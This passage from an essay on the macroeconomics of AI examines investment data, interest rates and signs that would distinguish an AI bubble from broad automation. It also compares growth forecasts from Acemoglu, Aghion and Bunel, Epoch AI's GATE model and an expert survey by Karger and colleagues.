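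Andrews and Farboodi discuss two effects that would lower yields even if investors expected faster growth. AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or faster growth may make government debt safer. A 30-year real yield of 10% would still be hard to explain without AI, but we could infer very little from a yield of 3%.

Share prices are also hard to interpret as evidence. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth raises future profits but also makes investors discount those profits more heavily, and that a risk of extinction lowers share prices.

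### What companies' investment implies

Companies' investment also indicates what they expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, studied Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 forecast is equivalent to 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s, though some of the spending is abroad.

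Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive AI must have become for this investment to break even. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so spending of $155 billion a year maintained a stock worth $620 billion. If the AI sector becomes x times as productive, companies want x times as much equipment. In billions of dollars, their spending from 2024 to 2027 is then

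155 + 620 × (x − 1) + 465 × x = 2,452

The terms cover the first year's wear, the expansion, and three more years of wear on the larger stock. Solving for x gives about 2.7. The total includes an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company has given official guidance. If spending stayed at its 2026 level instead, x would be about 2.4.

To look further ahead, they assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030:

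| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they compare the results with industry forecasts. They call the last row "singularity", but an extra 58% over seven years is less than 7% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, the total is only about a third of the rate needed for explosive growth.

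They also estimate long-run growth of about 7% a year from share prices. Investors require a return of about 8% and dividends provide about 1%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks doubled the payout, growth of about 6% would be enough.

The figure of 2.7 measures what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong. The companies may also be overinvesting because each hopes to win the same customers, as in Hanson's races. When Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the sole survivor, x ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

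Their model gives another reason not to rely on bond yields. In its main case, safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points.

### Which combination would be hard to explain away?

Rising investment and interest rates, even together, aren't enough to show that the conditions are being met. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy in which optimism alone raises both for a while. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy keeps the extra capital and interest rates end up lower than before. If it ends too soon, the economy returns to where it started.

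A better test is whether the returns companies actually earn stay high while they invest much more. Extra capital normally lowers returns, so sustained high returns would be direct evidence for Hanson's condition on the marginal project. Measuring productivity outside the computer industry and the network-adjusted capital share for robots and electronics also helps rule out other causes.

| What is happening | Investment as a share of output | Returns earned | Productivity outside computing | Network-adjusted capital share |
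|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble | Rises | Fall | No lasting change | Little change |
| Growing market power | Flat or falls | Rise | No rise | Rises |
| Heavy government borrowing | Falls | Rise somewhat | No rise | Little change |
| An ordinary technology boom | Rises | Rise, then fall back | Rises for some years | Little change |
| Machines replacing people throughout the economy | Rises a lot | Stay high | Keeps rising | Approaches 100% |

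Only the last row has all four measures rising and staying high. The high returns would have to be on new investment across many industries, because a few very profitable companies could raise the average. Productivity growth would also have to exceed its 1950s peak, because a return to that pace would be far from explosive. In mid-2026, investment was rising quickly, but productivity growth and the network-adjusted share were not.

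These signs together would be better at confirming a change than predicting one. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, paths with very different endings look the same for 75 years, so the absence of these signs today is weak evidence about the end of the century. But if robot factories could double in a year, statisticians might have only a year or two of unusual data before growth became explosive. In that case, the network-adjusted share would probably give the earliest warning, because people would have to become unnecessary in the robots' supply chain before the robots could multiply without them.

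## Why do complete forecasts disagree so widely?

Forecasts for AI range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth above 30% a year. Most use standard economics, and a few premises largely determine each result.

### Acemoglu's estimate and Hulten's theorem

One of the lowest forecasts comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He estimates that AI will raise TFP by about 0.7% in total over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

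He relies on Hulten's theorem, which also underlies the earlier growth accounting of farming and computers. Under this theorem, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by that activity's share of GDP times the fraction of its cost that the improvement saves.

For AI, the activities are the tasks that it makes cheaper. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split the calculation into four inputs and replaced three of Acemoglu's values with their own:

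| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Fraction of these where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved where companies use it | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

With Acemoglu's values, companies use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of GDP and cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Multiplying the two gives 0.7%. With Aghion and Bunel's values, companies use AI for tasks worth 30% of GDP and cut the cost of those tasks by about 23%.

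The share of tasks matters most, since raising it from 19.9% to 60% triples the result. The 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could make much quicker. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

Changing the second input more than doubles the result. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that, at the prices of the time, AI would pay for itself in only that fraction of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the fraction to about 50% within ten years.

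The third input depends on which experiments a forecaster counts. In the experiments, an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% more productive at first and about 25% more productive after a few months. Analysts gained 40% and programmers 56%. Acemoglu left out the programmers because their task was too narrow.

Both estimates treat a rise in productivity as an equal percentage cut in cost, which is accurate only for small changes. A worker who becomes 40% more productive costs 29% less per unit of work. Using 29% instead of 40% lowers Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to about 0.5 percentage points a year.

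Their estimates range from 0.07 points with the lowest published inputs to 1.24 points with the highest. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), written for the OECD, adds links between industries that supply each other and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points.

Aghion and Bunel also made a simpler estimate by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when factories adopted electricity, and in the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with computers and the internet. By this method, AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Both earlier surges ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's to end too once everyone has adopted it.

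### Can this method be used for AI that does most work?

Suppose AI did every task that people now do, at no cost. The first three inputs would be 100%, and the formula would give a saving of 57%. The same spending would then buy about 2.3 times as much, which is only 9% growth a year over ten years. So the formula can't produce a decade of explosive growth, whatever AI can do.

This is because the calculation counts only the money saved on work that people do today. It leaves out the extra work that AI could do if companies kept buying more of it. That extra work causes the growth in models where labour can be built up through investment. Aghion and Bunel also leave out AI that produces new ideas, which they think could raise growth permanently by an amount that is hard to estimate. They say their figure may therefore be a lower bound.

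Acemoglu's result is therefore a reasonable but narrow estimate of how much tools like those of 2023 would save over ten years. Even for that period, his inputs look dated, because they describe assistants that make a worker somewhat faster, and the best models now complete many freelance assignments on their own. If AI does a whole task for a tenth of a worker's pay, the saving is 90% rather than Acemoglu's 27%. But the estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel provide no evidence either way about AI that can do nearly all work.

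### How GATE reaches 20% growth

Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, does let AI workers multiply. It has three parts that form a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and algorithms. Together these determine the supply of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.
2. Developers use some of this computing power to train larger models, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest to run AI workers. Once automation gets going, each tenfold increase in training adds the same share of tasks.
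3. AI workers, people and ordinary capital produce output. Part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

In the standard version, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. Doing all of them takes a training run with about 60 billion times as much effective computing power as the largest run at that time. That figure goes back to a 2020 estimate based partly on the human brain, and users can choose other values from a range that spans a factor of 100 million.

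In GATE, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. Total factor productivity is constant and AI does no research, so growth comes from increases in the number of AI workers, the range of tasks they do and the capital they work with.

Potlogea and Ho report that growth in this version can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do 50–70% of tasks. They were surprised that growth rose so much well before full automation.

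The weak-links formula helps explain the result. If AI did 30% of tasks infinitely well and everyone moved to the other 70%, output would be about 2.5 times as large at this σ. An economy growing by 20% a year reaches that level in five years. At the historical pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti estimated, the same gain would take 21 years and add only about 4% a year. So the explosive result depends less on how many tasks AI can do than on how fast it takes them over.

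The speed comes from investment. In GATE, an imaginary planner takes the place of companies and savers. The planner knows exactly when each task will become automatable and invests whatever makes people best off over time. In the standard version, the planner spends 24% of world output on AI in 2025, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum. If the planner underestimates the benefits of research and is unsure how far automation can go, the figure falls to about 15%, compared with actual spending of around 1%.

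### The case for moderate confidence

Potlogea and Ho don't believe the dates GATE predicts, but growth in the model still sped up a great deal when they added obstacles, and they think this should make people more open to the possibility of explosive growth. They also note that some critics think GATE overstates growth because it leaves out obstacles such as market power, while others think it understates growth because it doesn't let AI improve its own software or raise total factor productivity. They conclude from this that people should be optimistic about AI's effect on growth but only moderately confident.

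Mistakes in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. The planner's investment is the only output we can already compare with reality, and it is more than ten times too high. The speed of automation depends on that investment, so the growth rates for the first few years deserve little weight. The result that still holds is that a σ of 0.61 is not low enough to prevent explosive growth if AI workers can multiply and companies quickly give them most tasks.

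The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. In Potlogea and Ho's example, an extreme skeptic gives growth above 30% this century less than a 1% chance, and an extreme believer gives it more than a 99% chance. Someone could accept their argument and still think the chance is 5%.

### What do experts expect?

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the US economy instead of building a model. The survey, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute and several economists, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final expert sample had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations). The survey also included 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it.

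Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and works as cheaply and reliably as people. Robots can also help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, a moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

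The table gives median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The last column gives the range from the median low forecast (with a 10% chance of slower growth) to the median high forecast (with a 10% chance of faster growth).

| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | Range for 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
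| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median is close to 30%, even when AI can outdo people at most work about fifteen years earlier. In the economists' rapid scenario, the US economy in 2050 is 25% larger than in their main forecast. That is within the range of 19% to 48% that the weak-links formula gave, with σ at 0.3, for the gain from perfect AI at computer work alone. The economists therefore seem to expect either that the scenario's robots and automated researchers will add little by 2050 or that adoption will be very slow.

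Their written explanations support the second reading. Economists most often cited the decades that companies took to adopt electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The instructions had reminded everyone that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or other obstacles could delay its use.

These are reasons to expect a delay, but the forecasts contain no calculation of how long it would last and no explanation of why it would still hold growth down after 15 to 20 years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. They also cut off the distributions at 10% when they measured how much forecasts varied, so the results are little help in estimating the chance of 30% growth.

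### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues divided the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–2049 into parts. About 80% was each person's own uncertainty, 19% was disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% was disagreement about AI progress itself. This is evidence against the common view that forecasters agree on the economics and differ about how capable AI will become.

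The last part is small because the economists think AI progress makes little difference to growth. For 2025–2029, their median forecast is about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. An economist who gives that scenario a 20% chance should therefore expect only about 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 7%. Even if the economists agreed that progress would be rapid, the middle half of their growth forecasts would range from 2.9% to 4.5%.

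The split is harder to interpret for the 2040s, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If one economist expects AI to keep improving for twenty more years and another expects it to stall, the analysis counts their disagreement as one about economics. The same can happen if, within a scenario, one imagines AI that barely qualifies as "rapid" and another imagines far more capable AI. But the split is almost the same for 2025–2029, at 16% and 0.3%, and progress after 2030 can't affect those years.

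News about AI should therefore change these forecasts very little. If the economists raised the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, their expected growth in the late 2040s would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. In February 2026, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher chance, but its economic forecasts hardly differed.

Agreeing on when AI will arrive wouldn't resolve the disagreement about growth either. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), which Karger and colleagues cite, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. Two forecasters could accept that date and still expect different growth afterwards, one 3% and the other 30%.

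### The premises side by side

The disagreement comes more from whether the economy can keep adding AI workers, and how quickly those workers take over tasks, than from the share of tasks AI can do or the value of σ. The share of tasks doesn't explain the ranking of the forecasts, since GATE gives 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks, even with extra obstacles, while the surveyed economists expect 3.5% from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Jones and Tonetti get both slow and very fast growth with the same σ of 0.3.

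| Forecast | Scope of automation | σ between tasks | Is research automated? | Horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI lowers the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP | Not used | No | Ten years | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI lowers the cost of tasks worth 30% of GDP | Not used | No | Ten years | 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Automation continues at its past pace | 0.3 | Gradually | 2075 | 2.5% per person |
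| Karger and colleagues, economists | AI can surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | Up to each person | AI can do much of it | 2045–2049 | 3.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | The same | Up to each person | AI can do much of it | 2045–2049 | 5.3% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | All machines improve as fast as computers have | 0.3 | Gradually | 2040 | Nearly 10% per person |
| *GATE* with extra obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks | 0.61 | No | When AI reaches 40% | 12% |
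| *GATE*, standard version | AI can do 50–70% of tasks | 0.61 | No | When AI reaches 50–70% | 30% |
| Davidson's 2021 report | AI can do nearly all work | Differs between models | Yes | By 2100 | Over 30%, with a chance of more than one in three |
| Davidson and colleagues' simulation | All software research and 5% of other tasks | 1 | Software fully, the rest 5% | Six years | Infinite in the equations |
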